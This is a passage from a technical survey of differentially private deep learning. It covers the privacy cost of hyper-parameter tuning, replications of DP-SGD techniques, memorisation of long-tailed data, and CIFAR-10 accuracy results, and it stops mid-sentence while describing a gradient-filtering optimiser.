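Some extra privacy loss remains. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) constructs an algorithm that produces a poor, medium or good model. In a single run, one record makes a medium model 2.7 times as likely and a good one 2.7 times less likely. A long search ends with a medium model only if it draws one and never draws a good one. When the number of runs follows a geometric distribution, the probability of that is roughly proportional to the chance of a medium model divided by the square of the chance of a good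 one. The record therefore changes this probability by a factor of almost 2.7³, and a search made of runs with ε = 1 has an ε of 2.96.

This is almost the same as the 3ε bound that Liu and Talwar proved for δ = 0. Papernot and Steinke generalised that bound to (2 + η)ε, where η is a parameter of the distribution of K, not the learning rate. The geometric distribution has η = 1, and the logarithmic distribution has η = 0, which gives a bound of 2ε. A smaller η strengthens the privacy guarantee but makes short searches more common. With a logarithmic distribution that averages ten runs, about 27% of searches try only one setting.

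DP-SGD has a nonzero δ, so calculating its privacy loss requires a longer formula that treats the run as adding Gaussian noise to a single number. For a run with μ = 1.67 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives the totals below.

| Number of runs | ε if the number is fixed (composition) | ε if the number is random (logarithmic, same average) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 210 | 14.8 |

Papernot and Steinke say that tuning doubles or even triples ε, and suggest that papers could report ε both with and without tuning. Their guarantee covers only searches that choose candidates in advance. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that practitioners commonly use Bayesian search, in which each trial depends on earlier results. They describe private tuning as still in its infancy.

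The bound may overstate what tuning usually leaks. Xiang and colleagues attacked the whole tuning procedure to try to tell whether one extra record was in the data. With ordinary training images, an untampered score and ε = 4 per run, they measured a leakage of about 2, even when the extra record had an artificial worst-case gradient. The leakage exceeded 4 only when they also emptied the training set and rigged the score in the attacker's favour. It was then between 4.3 and 4.7, against a proven bound of 6.79.

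They also proved a tighter bound by using the full trade-off between false alarms and correct detections instead of a single pair (ε, δ). When each run has μ = 1 and the number of runs follows a geometric distribution with mean 100, selection adds 3.3 to ε under this bound, compared with 16.5 when the analysis uses only the pair.

### Cheaper searches and fewer settings

A search can also lose less privacy, and take less computation, if it tunes on a random subset of the data, as in the method of Antti Koskela and Tejas Kulkarni (2023). If the subset is a tenth of the data, any one record has a 90% chance of being left out of the search. By the standard formula for subsampling, this lowers the search's ε from 1 to about 0.16. The proportional reduction is much smaller at loose budgets, where an ε of 12.5 falls only to about 10.2. The final training run adds its own privacy loss.

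Trials at very low ε add even less to the total privacy loss, because the squares of μ add up. A trial at ε = 0.2 has μ ≈ 0.06, so ten of them would raise the total ε for a final run at ε = 8 by less than 0.1. Panda and colleagues rely on such trials, but accuracy at ε = 0.2 may be too low to show which settings are better.

Another approach is to tune fewer settings. Automatic clipping removes the need to tune the clipping bound, but the learning rate and the number of steps still need tuning.

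### What the headline accuracies leave out

Most headline accuracies are reported with privacy budgets that do not account for tuning. De and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not count it, and that they preferred thorough sweeps on the same dataset to learn how the settings affect accuracy. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, examined 11 techniques that had claimed record results, including the one by De and colleagues, and none of the papers counted the search toward its privacy budget. Only two used a separate validation set for tuning.

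The formula behind the table above allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy would drop if the privacy budget covered tuning. To keep the total at ε = 8, each run could use only about ε = 4.8 with an average of ten runs, or about ε = 4 with an average of a hundred. Training from scratch on CIFAR-10, De and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8 and 73.5% at ε = 4, so including the search in the budget would lower accuracy by around six to eight percentage points. Their ImageNet classifier with public pre-training reached 86.7% at ε = 8 and 86.0% at ε = 4, so it would lose less than one point.

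These figures are proven upper bounds, and the attacks by Xiang and colleagues suggest that the real leakage is smaller. However, a random search of ten runs would probably find worse settings than a thorough sweep. Tuning on public data avoids the extra privacy loss, provided the best settings carry over to the private data.

### Testing 11 techniques again

In a study first published in 2024, Bao and Bindschaedler also tested whether the 11 techniques work, but only for image classification with DP-SGD. They repeated each paper's own experiments, then tried the techniques with other datasets, networks and values of ε. All 11 gave results consistent with the original papers in the original settings, and seven fully delivered their claimed improvements in the new settings.

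Small gains are hard to verify because privacy noise adds to the usual randomness of the starting weights and the order of the data. A 16-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with 500 different random seeds reached accuracies from 64.1% to 68.6%. The standard deviation was 0.93 points, compared with 0.68 without privacy. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a one-point gain based on one run of each method is weak evidence of an improvement. Accuracy varied much less for fine-tuned networks, but privacy increased the variation by a larger factor, from a standard deviation of 0.02 points without privacy to 0.23 at ε = 0.5.

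Bao and Bindschaedler used a paired t-test to separate real gains from luck. The test pairs runs of the new method and the baseline that share a dataset and conditions, takes the difference in accuracy for each pair, and divides the average difference by its standard error. The gain counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce a ratio that large less than 5% of the time.

They also computed an effect size, the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the typical standard deviation between runs. As a rule of thumb, reliably detecting an effect of size d takes about 16/d² pairs of runs. Three pairs are plenty for an effect of 12, but an effect of 0.22 would need about 330. Most of their tests used three runs, so a small gain could be real and still fail the test.

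Choosing which runs to report can also make a method appear better when it isn't. In one simulation, the best three of ten runs served as the "new method" and three random runs of the same method served as the baseline. With privacy, the new method counted as better in 36% to 40% of cases under a common rule of thumb based on non-overlapping standard deviations, and in 15% to 19% under the t-test. Without privacy, the rates were 35% and 14%, so selection causes most of the problem and privacy noise adds only a little. In private training, choosing the best seed is also a search over private runs. If an attacker can work out the seed, the noise no longer protects privacy.

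| Technique | Result in the replication | Held up? |
|---|---|---|
| Large batches with high noise | 68.9% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 7.42, against 70.1% in the original | Yes |
| Changing the order of activation and normalisation layers | 74.1% for the best order and 65.7% for the worst at ε = 8 | Yes |
| Averaging each image's gradient over several altered copies before clipping | 71.7% rose to 77.8% at ε = 8, with almost no gain at ε = 0.1 | Yes |
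| DP-Mix, which also blends altered copies of an image | 71.7% rose to 78.5% at ε = 8 | Yes |
| Hand-designed image features | Better than altered copies at ε = 1 and 2, worse at ε = 8 | Yes |
| Pre-training on images generated by random processes | 72.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, against 70.8% after pre-training on satellite photographs | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the classifier, normalisation layers and 1% of the convolution weights | Beat full fine-tuning on the original three datasets | Yes |
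| ScaleNorm, an extra normalisation layer | Gained 1 point alone, lost 1 point when combined with the best layer order | No |
| Mixed ghost clipping, a faster way to clip | No significant gain on one pre-trained network, 2.3 points worse on another | No |
| Automatic clipping | Same accuracy as standard clipping on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | No |
| Fine-tuning only the first and last layers | Similar to or worse than fine-tuning the last layer alone | No |

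Some of these verdicts are open to argument. Automatic clipping did remove a setting, as intended. Fine-tuning 1% of the convolution weights counts as a success because it beat its own baseline, but on Caltech 256, a collection of everyday objects, it reached 42.6%, while fine-tuning only the last layer reached 80.7%. DP-Mix is Bao's own method. The gain from reordering layers also depends on the baseline. The study's baseline order already reached 71.7%, so the best order added only 2.4 points at ε = 8. At ε = 1 it added 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

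The most reliable gains came from large batches and from averaging gradients over altered copies of each image. The averaging uses no extra privacy budget because it happens before clipping, so each image still contributes only one clipped gradient per step. Combining techniques often brought no further gain. While testing a clipping method, Bao and Bindschaedler accidentally set a new record of 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. They used ordinary clipping, a strong pre-trained network and some tuning, and they argue that the result is not meaningful progress.

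A technique that works on CIFAR-10 may also fail on the kind of data that needs privacy. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) applied the techniques of De and colleagues one after another to medical images at ε = 3. Averaging over altered copies usually helped on the chest X-rays of CheXpert but not on the retinal photographs of EyePACS. Raising the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 also helped in most CheXpert experiments but not on EyePACS. These experiments trained for 20 epochs, which is only about 170 steps on the smaller EyePACS set at the larger batch size. That is probably too few, and the larger batches did help one network when it trained for longer.

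### When a tighter accountant looks like a better method

The choice of accountant also changes the reported ε, even though the network and its accuracy stay the same. For a run with μ = 1.67 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the simplest conversion from Rényi differential privacy gives ε = 9.4, a refined conversion gives 8.6, and a lossless accountant gives 8.0.

More often, papers fix ε at 8 and calculate the noise with a privacy accountant. The simplest conversion then requires about 15% more noise than a lossless accountant, and the refined one about 6% more. Judging by how the accuracy of De and colleagues changes with ε, this extra noise lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly one to two points when training from scratch, as much as ScaleNorm appeared to gain. De and colleagues used a Rényi accountant, so a later paper with a lossless one has a small advantage over them. Bao and Bindschaedler also note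 a similar difference, of one to two points, between two software implementations of the same method.

Mokhtari and colleagues recommend naming the accountant in every paper and using an exact one in new work on DP-SGD. They also run a public leaderboard that records the accountant and any public training data. They mark each entry as unverified until someone reproduces the result and vouches for its privacy proof, because such proofs often contain mistakes.

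## Why complex datasets are harder to learn privately

Private training lowers accuracy by about one percentage point on handwritten digits and by far more on ImageNet. A ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, reaches about 75% on ImageNet without privacy, while Kurakin and colleagues got 47.9% at ε = 10 with public pre-training. Researchers have proposed three causes. Complex tasks need large networks, which receive more noise. Complex datasets contain many rare cases that privacy prevents a network from learning. Private datasets may be too small for a network to learn its own visual features through the noise. A better algorithm could remove only the obstacles specific to DP-SGD, so it also matters whether each one applies to every private method.

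### The number of weights

The length of the noise vector in DP-SGD grows with the square root of the number of weights. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) proved in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* that, for some problems, every private method has an error penalty that grows at the same rate.

Their problem is simple. Each of n data points is a vector d with p coordinates, all equal to +1/√p or −1/√p, so every point has length 1. The model is a vector θ of length at most 1, and its loss on a point is −⟨θ, d⟩, which is low when θ points the same way as d. Take any (ε, δ)-private method with δ much smaller than 1/n. For some dataset, with probability at least 1/3, its total loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least a constant times

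min( n, √p/ε )

Per data point, the penalty is √p/(εn), up to a maximum at which the method has learned essentially nothing.

The best θ points along the sum of the data, so finding it means estimating p averages at once, which no private method can do accurately with too few records. If a method found θ, rescaling its output would give the averages more accurately than this limit allows. Bassily and colleagues also showed that noisy SGD matches the bound up to logarithmic factors for convex losses. Their version takes n² steps on one example each, or n epochs. That would be 50,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with a few hundred in the runs of De and colleagues.

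The bound does not explain why ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10. At ε = 1, a network with 2.7 million weights trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images has √p/(εn) ≈ 0.033. A network with 25 million weights trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images has 0.004, so by this measure ImageNet should be about eight times easier. The extra weights alone therefore can't be the reason ImageNet is harder, though the comparison leaves out a scale factor (the longest possible gradient times the size of the region the weights may occupy) that could well be larger for ImageNet.

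The theorem is also about the worst dataset, one in which every coordinate carries its own information. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, asked what happens when only a few directions matter. For each k, they consider a k-dimensional subspace that captures most of the gradient, and call the greatest length left outside it G_k. Suppose the loss is convex, the weights may move anywhere, and G_k ≤ G₀·k^(−c) for some c above 1/2. Then the average excess loss of DP-SGD is at most of the order of

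G₀D · ( √(ln(1/δ)) / (εn) )^(2c/(1+2c))

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The number of weights does not appear. The proof balances the noise in the k main directions, which grows with k, against the learning lost outside them, which shrinks with k. With c = 1, n = 50,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best k is about 600, whether the model has a million weights or a billion. The size of the model still affects the number of steps the theorem requires.

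Li and colleagues tested how dimension affects the loss on an artificial problem with 10,000 records at ε = 2. The loss rose with dimension when all directions mattered equally, but stayed almost flat when importance decayed across directions, even though the gradients still had components in every dimension.

They then privately fine-tuned about 7 million weights of a small language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The model reached about 90% accuracy at ε = 8, against 92% without privacy. Next they found the main directions of its gradients and trained again. This time they kept only the part of each averaged gradient that lay in the top k directions, while adding noise to all 7 million weights. With k = 100, the model did as well as before. The experiment matches the theorem only loosely, because the strength of the k-th direction fell like k^(−0.6). At that rate,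 the gradient's length outside the top k directions falls only like k^(−0.1), much more slowly than the theorem needs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not fully validate their condition.

Networks trained from scratch give similar evidence. The 40-layer network of De and colleagues, which has about 8.9 million weights, beat their 16-layer network by one to two points at every ε from 2 to 8. The larger network was also trained with larger batches and more altered copies of each image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. At ε = 1 the smaller network was 0.4 points ahead, within the variation between runs, and a separate experiment found that the best depth rises with ε. Fine-tuning large pre-trained networks works better still, reaching up to 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8 in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*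 (2023). However, a pre-trained network may need only small changes.

Tramèr and Boneh tested the effect of size more directly. They privately trained a linear classifier on the output of a ScatterNet, a fixed cascade of filters that respond to edges at several scales and angles. The filters are not learned, so they use no privacy budget. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this classifier was more accurate than the network that learned from raw pixels, even though it had more weights (40,000 against 26,000). On CIFAR-10 the pixel network was larger, with 551,000 weights against 155,000, but shrinking it to 168,000 hardly changed its accuracy. DP-SGD does add noise in proportion to √p, but most of that noise seems to land in directions that barely affect the predictions.

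### Rare examples

The long-tail argument starts from the data instead of the network. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers an explanation of why ordinary networks fit even mislabelled and bizarre training images, and that explanation also implies a limit on private learning. The argument rests on four premises.

1. Each class is a mixture of many distinct kinds of example. Photographs of birds differ in species, angle, distance and background, and a few kinds are common while a great many are rare.
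2. A learner can't predict the label of a kind reliably until it has seen at least one example of it.
3. A learner that has seen a kind once can't tell how common it is. It may make up about 1/n of all data, in which case learning it will pay off on new data, or it may be a freak that never recurs.
4. Kinds with frequencies around 1/n together make up a substantial share of the data.

A learner that wants the lowest error therefore has to memorise the label of every one-off example, including the freaks. Feldman measures memorisation as the probability that the trained model gets an example right, minus the probability that it would have done so had the example been missing from the training set. The theorem then puts a price on each one-off example that the model gets wrong:

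expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. For n = 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common kind has frequency proportional to 1/i), τ₁ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind in the training set. A learner that doesn't memorise them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible error, which is about 15% when there are ten classes.

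Feldman also worked out how the loss in accuracy varies with the dataset. The table assumes ten classes, Zipf frequencies, and a learner for which including an example in the training set raises the chance of classifying it correctly by at most 50 percentage points. With ten classes, label privacy at ε = ln 6 (about 1.8) imposes the same limit.

| Kinds of example | Training examples | Best possible error | Extra error from the limit |
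|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Private training loses twice as much accuracy if a dataset has five times as many kinds of examples, or if it has a fifth as much data. When a dataset mixes a large group and a small one, the small group therefore loses more accuracy.

Premise 2 is the hardest to check for real networks. The argument also needs a link between examples, so that learning the label of one bird photograph changes the predictions for others of its kind. Feldman proves this for some linear classifiers in high dimensions and argues that it is likely for deep networks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes an information-theoretic version of the argument but cautions that it is unclear how far such results apply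 to typical datasets. The loss of accuracy from not memorising rare examples could be larger than Feldman's formula implies. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising them also helps a model handle new combinations of features.

### How well a private model can learn a one-off example

Differential privacy directly limits memorisation. Suppose an image appears once in a dataset with 1,000 classes, and a model trained without it would label it correctly with probability 1/1000, no better than a guess. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding the image can raise that probability to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. At ε = 1, the model labels the image correctly at most 0.27% of the time (plus δ), whatever the training method. Feldman's version of this bound covers even methods that protect only the labels and publish only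 predictions.

At ε = 8 the factor is 2,981, which puts the cap at 298%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the theorem sets no limit once ε reaches ln(1000), about 6.9.

With k similar examples, ε becomes kε, as it does for a patient with several X-rays, so the cap becomes e^(kε)/1000, plus a multiple of δ. At ε = 1, the cap exceeds 1 when k = 7, so the theorem doesn't rule out perfectly learning a kind that appears seven times.

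This cap depends only on ε and δ, and DP-SGD satisfies a stricter limit. A long run of DP-SGD behaves roughly like a single test to tell apart two bell curves a distance μ apart (see the section on the privacy budget). If the model gets an image right with probability p₀ without training on it, training on it can raise that probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + μ). For k similar examples, kμ replaces μ. The table compares the two limits for p₀ = 1/1000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, leaving out the small δ terms.

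| Similar examples k | Any method, ε = 1 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | Any method, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% | no limit | 8% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.5% | no limit | 60% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 1.1% | no limit | 97% |
| 5 | 15% | 4% | no limit | almost 100% |
| 7 | no limit | 12% | no limit | almost 100% |
| 10 | no limit | 35% | no limit | almost 100% |

The DP-SGD columns rely on the bell-curve approximation, which is less reliable for events as rare as 1 in 1,000. Still, DP-SGD at ε = 8 can hardly learn a one-off image whose label is otherwise unpredictable. The general theorem and the definition of privacy both allow learning it at that ε, so a different private method might succeed.

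Sander and colleagues' comparison of signal and noise gives a related limit. When σ is large, one example can move the weights over a whole run by at most about μ standard deviations of the accumulated noise, where μ is 0.27 at ε = 1 and 1.67 at ε = 8. This limit doesn't depend on the number of steps, so training longer doesn't make rare examples easier to learn.

These limits are tight only because p₀ is so low. If a model trained on the rest of the data already has a 30% chance of labeling a rare image correctly, the cap at ε = 1 is 82%. Good features raise p₀, which is one way public pre-training can help.

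Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analysed how a neural network trained with DP-SGD learns features when the data contain a rare subpopulation. They proved that the network's test error on that subpopulation is significantly larger than its overall test error. Clipping and noise together keep the network from memorising rare but informative examples. Unlike Feldman's theorem, this result is specific to DP-SGD. It is consistent with the loss that Rehn and colleagues measured on hard classes when they set the clipping bound too low.

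Earlier experiments also support this. Feldman describes work in which Nicholas Carlini, Úlfar Erlingsson and Nicolas Papernot ranked images by the strictest privacy level at which a private model still classified them correctly. The images that private models got wrong and ordinary models got right were atypical or outliers.

### How much ImageNet depends on memorised images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation in ordinary training. Removing ImageNet images one at a time and retraining would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images. They used the same networks to estimate memorisation of every image, by comparing how often the networks trained on it classified it correctly with how often the others did.

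About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. These were a mixture of atypical photographs, outliers and wrongly labelled images. Removing them from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images.

They also looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where including the training image in the training set made the network at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify the test image correctly. If premise 2 is right, such pairs should exist, and most of the test images in them should depend on only one training image.

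| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the data, lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the loss came from the 888 affected test images, on which accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. Some of this is an artefact of how the dataset was assembled, since the pairs with the strongest influence, above 0.4, were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those were different photographs that looked alike.

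Private training from scratch on ImageNet loses around 40 points of accuracy, while only a few per cent of test images are affected by the long tail, so the long tail probably explains only a small part of the loss. Removing memorised images lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. This understates the accuracy lost without any memorisation, because a network trained on the remaining two-thirds memorises some of those images. But the true loss would have to be more than ten times larger to account for the whole gap.

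Another experiment by Feldman and Zhang suggests that the difficulty lies in learning features. They took the internal representation of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets of the data. Only 38 images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The network had already memorised the images in its earlier layers, which a network trained privately from scratch has to learn from noisy gradients.

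### How much more data learned features need

Tramèr and Boneh investigated why fixed filters beat learned features in private training, after ruling out the number of weights as the explanation. At ε = 3 on CIFAR-10, their best classifier on ScatterNet features reached 69.3% accuracy, while the best network trained on pixels in their own search reached 59.2%. They then trained both kinds of model with and without noise, clipping gradients in every case. At a high learning rate, every model learned quickly without noise and did badly with it. At a low learning rate, noise made little difference, but only the models with fixed features learned quickly. The best learning rate for private training was about ten times lower than for training without noise. A network that starts from pixels therefore needs many small steps, and under a fixed privacy budget, taking more steps means adding more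 noise to each one.

More data relaxes this constraint. For a given batch size, σ and ε, the formula for μ allows the number of steps to grow with the square of the dataset's size. Ten times the data allows a hundred times as many steps, which is ten times as many epochs. A trainer can instead keep the number of steps the same and cut the noise in each one by up to a factor of ten.

To measure the effect, Tramèr and Boneh added 500,000 small web photographs to CIFAR-10. A network trained on CIFAR-10 labeled the added images. They trained on subsets of 10,000 to 550,000 images at ε = 3, with δ set to 1/(2N). Learned features outperformed the fixed ones only with about ten times as much private data as CIFAR-10 contains. Tramèr and Boneh note that a company with data from millions of phones could collect that much, but most medical projects could not. The stated privacy guarantee is slightly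 too strong, because the added labels depend on the CIFAR-10 images.

Better training has since removed the need for extra data in this case. Using only CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, De and colleagues reached 70.7% at ε = 3 with learned features, slightly above the ScatterNet result. Fixed features were still ahead at stricter budgets, with 60.3% against 56.8% at ε = 1, but a linear classifier on ScatterNet features reaches only about 71% on CIFAR-10 even without privacy. The tenfold figure therefore describes the small networks and training methods of 2020 at one value of ε, and the amount of extra data that learned features need changes as methods improve.

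The calculation with μ also suggests why ImageNet remains hard despite its size. A pattern that k examples share can push the weights by at most about kμ standard deviations of the noise. For a given μ, this limit depends on how many images share the pattern, not on the total number of images. An ImageNet class has about 1,280 images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the limit is about a quarter as large for whatever distinguishes one class from the rest. Edges and textures that appear in every class benefit from all 1.28 million images. The limit is a rough best case that assumes the shared gradients line up and stay constant throughout training, which they don't. It still implies that extra images help a rare class only if they show that class or something like it.

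Theory of feature learning under privacy noise is recent. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) analyses noisy gradient descent on a two-layer network, using images in which some patches contain a class-related signal and others contain irrelevant noise. Learning the signal privately requires a higher signal-to-noise ratio in the data than ordinary training does. The analysis also predicts that whenever ordinary training memorises the irrelevant noise, private training does too, and generalises poorly despite a small training loss. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the small gap between training and test accuracy that Abadi and colleagues measured, so real photographs may behave differently from the model's data.

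These results concern noisy gradient descent, and the tenfold measurement used DP-SGD, so they don't prove that every private method needs so much data to learn features. Bassily and colleagues' bound applies to every private method, but the data it requires grows with √p/ε only for the worst dataset. It is unknown whether natural images are close to that worst case. If they aren't, a method that found the few important directions using little of the privacy budget could learn features from far fewer images than DP-SGD needs.

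## Accuracy on images without public data

A network trained only on private images can either learn its visual features from noisy gradients, which takes many steps, or start from hand-designed features and learn only how to combine them. Until 2022, hand-designed features gave the best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3 and below. Learned features have since overtaken them at looser privacy budgets, mostly through changes to the network and the training procedure.

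### Hand-designed features

The strongest hand-designed features came from the ScatterNet that Tramèr and Boneh used. It passes each colour channel of an image through 16 small wave-shaped filters, one for each combination of two scales and eight angles, and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. It then passes the eight fine-scale response maps through the eight coarse-scale filters, which gives 64 more maps that capture textures and corners. It blurs all the maps, along with the original channel, and keeps one value for each 4 × 4 block of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image becomes 243 maps of 8 × 8 values, or 15,552 numbers, about five times as many as in the original.

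With DP-SGD at ε = 3, a linear classifier on these features reached 67.0% on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network reached 69.3%.

These results depend heavily on rescaling the features, because large inputs produce large gradients, which clipping cuts down. Mokhtari and colleagues trained the small convolutional network on ScatterNet features at ε = 3 and got 55.2% without rescaling. Subtracting each map's average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation raised accuracy to 68.3%. These statistics come from private images, so the trainer has to add noise to them and count them towards the privacy budget. Group normalisation, which uses only the current image, gave 66.0% to 66.5%.

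### How learned features caught up

De and colleagues began with a 40-layer Wide ResNet that reaches more than 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without privacy. They removed its batch normalisation, which DP-SGD can't use, and trained it at ε = 8 with batches of 256. It classified 50.8% of 5,000 held-out images correctly. Five changes, added in turn, raised accuracy to 79.7%. They retuned the learning rate and noise level after each change and ran every configuration five times.

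| Change, added in order | Held-out accuracy | Gain in points | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50.8% | | 51.2% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% | 15.5 | 67.9% |
| Batches of 4,096 instead of 256 | 70.0% | 3.7 | 73.4% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | 1.2 | 74.7% |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% | 7.2 | 79.4% |
| Parameter averaging | 79.7% | 1.3 | 81.5% |

Group normalisation brought the largest gain. Without normalisation, the internal values of a deep network tend to grow or shrink from layer to layer, which makes training slow or unstable. Batch normalisation prevents this in ordinary training. Group normalisation splits the channels of a single image into groups, 16 in this case, and rescales the values within each group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each block of a residual network adds a correction to its input, and De and colleagues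 found it crucial to normalise this correction so that it cannot overwhelm the input.

Larger batches helped because σ is very low at 256 images per batch, as the section on batch size explains.

Before each convolution, weight standardisation subtracts the mean from the weights feeding each output channel and divides by their standard deviation. This involves no data, so it uses none of the privacy budget. The gain of 1.2 points is only slightly larger than the 1.0-point spread between runs for this configuration, so this is the least certain of the five changes. De and colleagues say it helps most with large batches.

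The fourth change makes data augmentation work under privacy. Ordinary training shows the network a randomly cropped or mirrored copy of each image, which makes the network less sensitive to such changes. When De and colleagues did this with DP-SGD, accuracy fell, probably because the random alterations make the gradients vary more and training then needs more steps. Using many copies of each image in the same step would reduce this variation. But if each of 16 copies had its own clipped gradient, one image could shift the sum by 16C, and the noise would have to be 16 times as large. De and colleagues therefore average the gradients of the K copies first and clip the average:

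contribution of image i = clip( (1/K) · Σⱼ gᵢⱼ )

where gᵢⱼ is the gradient for copy j of image i. On the 16-layer version of the network, accuracy kept rising as K went from 2 to 32.

Using more copies takes more computing time because each copy needs its own gradient. De and colleagues used K = 32 and about 655 epochs for the final run of the 40-layer network, which required as many gradient computations as 21,000 ordinary epochs.

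Parameter averaging keeps a running average of the weights, which moves a small fraction of the way towards the current weights after each step. The trainer publishes this average at the end. Averaging smooths out part of the random movement that the noise causes. It does not weaken the privacy guarantee, since the privacy analysis already assumes that an attacker sees the weights after every step. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points, and the spread between runs fell from 0.9 to 0.2 points.

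De and colleagues left out dropout and weight decay, forms of regularisation they had found harmful under privacy. They also kept the learning rate constant, because reducing it during the run brought no benefit. They summarise their approach as looking for methods that reach high training accuracy in fewer steps without privacy, because those methods are likely to help under privacy too. The training accuracies in the table support this. The final network was still far from having learned the training set, classifying only 81.5% of its images correctly.

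The techniques seem to suit deep networks that learn their own features. Mokhtari and colleagues applied the same sequence to the small network on ScatterNet features at ε = 3, training for a fixed 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, larger batches lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 66.5%, weight standardisation raised it to 69.0%, using eight altered copies of each image added 0.2 points, and parameter averaging lowered it by 1.1 points.

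### Test accuracy at each ε

For the official test, De and colleagues retrained on all 50,000 training images. The table compares their results with the ScatterNet results, all at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on ScatterNet features | 60.3% | 67.2% | 69.3% | | | |
| 16-layer network, learned features | 56.8% | 64.9% | 69.2% | 71.9% | 77.0% | 79.5% |
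| 40-layer network, learned features | 56.4% | 65.9% | 70.7% | 73.5% | 78.8% | 81.4% |

The best earlier result near ε = 8 was 71.7% accuracy, from a nine-layer residual network by Klause and coauthors. Each halving of ε lowers the 40-layer network's accuracy by 7.6 to 9.5 points. At ε = 8, it is about 14 points less accurate than the same network trained without privacy, and at ε = 1 the gap is almost 40 points.

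Klause and coauthors soon combined these techniques with their own normalisation layer, ScaleNorm, and reached 82.5% at ε = 8. That is 1.1 points above the earlier result, but Bao and Bindschaedler's replication found no reliable gain from ScaleNorm, so the two results are best treated as equal.

The large improvement at strict budgets came from pretraining on synthetic images. In 2023, Tang and three coauthors trained a 16-layer network without privacy on images from random processes, such as an image generator with untrained weights. The network learned to recognise when two altered pictures came from the same synthetic image, which taught it to respond to edges, shapes and textures. They then used DP-SGD to train it further on the private photographs. It reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, roughly 15 points above the result of De and colleagues, and Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced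 this.

The method uses no real photographs besides the private ones, so most comparisons count it as training without public data. But it includes a long non-private training phase, which gives it an advantage over a random start because the private steps no longer have to learn basic visual features. A gain this large from synthetic images supports the previous section's argument that learning features is the main obstacle at strict privacy budgets.

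### Filtering the noise after it is added

Some recent optimisers try to remove noise from the gradients before using them. The true gradient changes gradually from step to step while the noise is new each time, so averaging over several steps keeps most of the signal and removes some of the noise. The filter works only on gradients that are already private, so it uses no extra privacy budget. The matrix factorisation methods described earlier instead correlate the noise before releasing the gradients, so their privacy accounting must include the correlation.

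The optimiser DOPPLER applies a low-pass filter to the noisy gradients, which suppresses rapid changes. Another optimiser, DiSK, keeps a running average, giving weight κ to the newest noisy gradient and 1 − κ to the previous average. If the noise is independent between steps, this multiplies its variance by κ/(2 − κ), or 0.54 for κ = 0.7. However, the average lags behind a steadily changing gradient. DiSK reduces this lag by computing each example's gradient both at the current weights and at the point the weights would reach if they kept moving in the same direction. It combines the two gradients before clipping, so each example still contributes at most C, but every step takes two gradient computations.

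Dm, Do and colleagues (2026), in *FIBER*, replaced the running average with a filter that also tracks the trend of the gradient. With their recommended setting, the filtered gradient is

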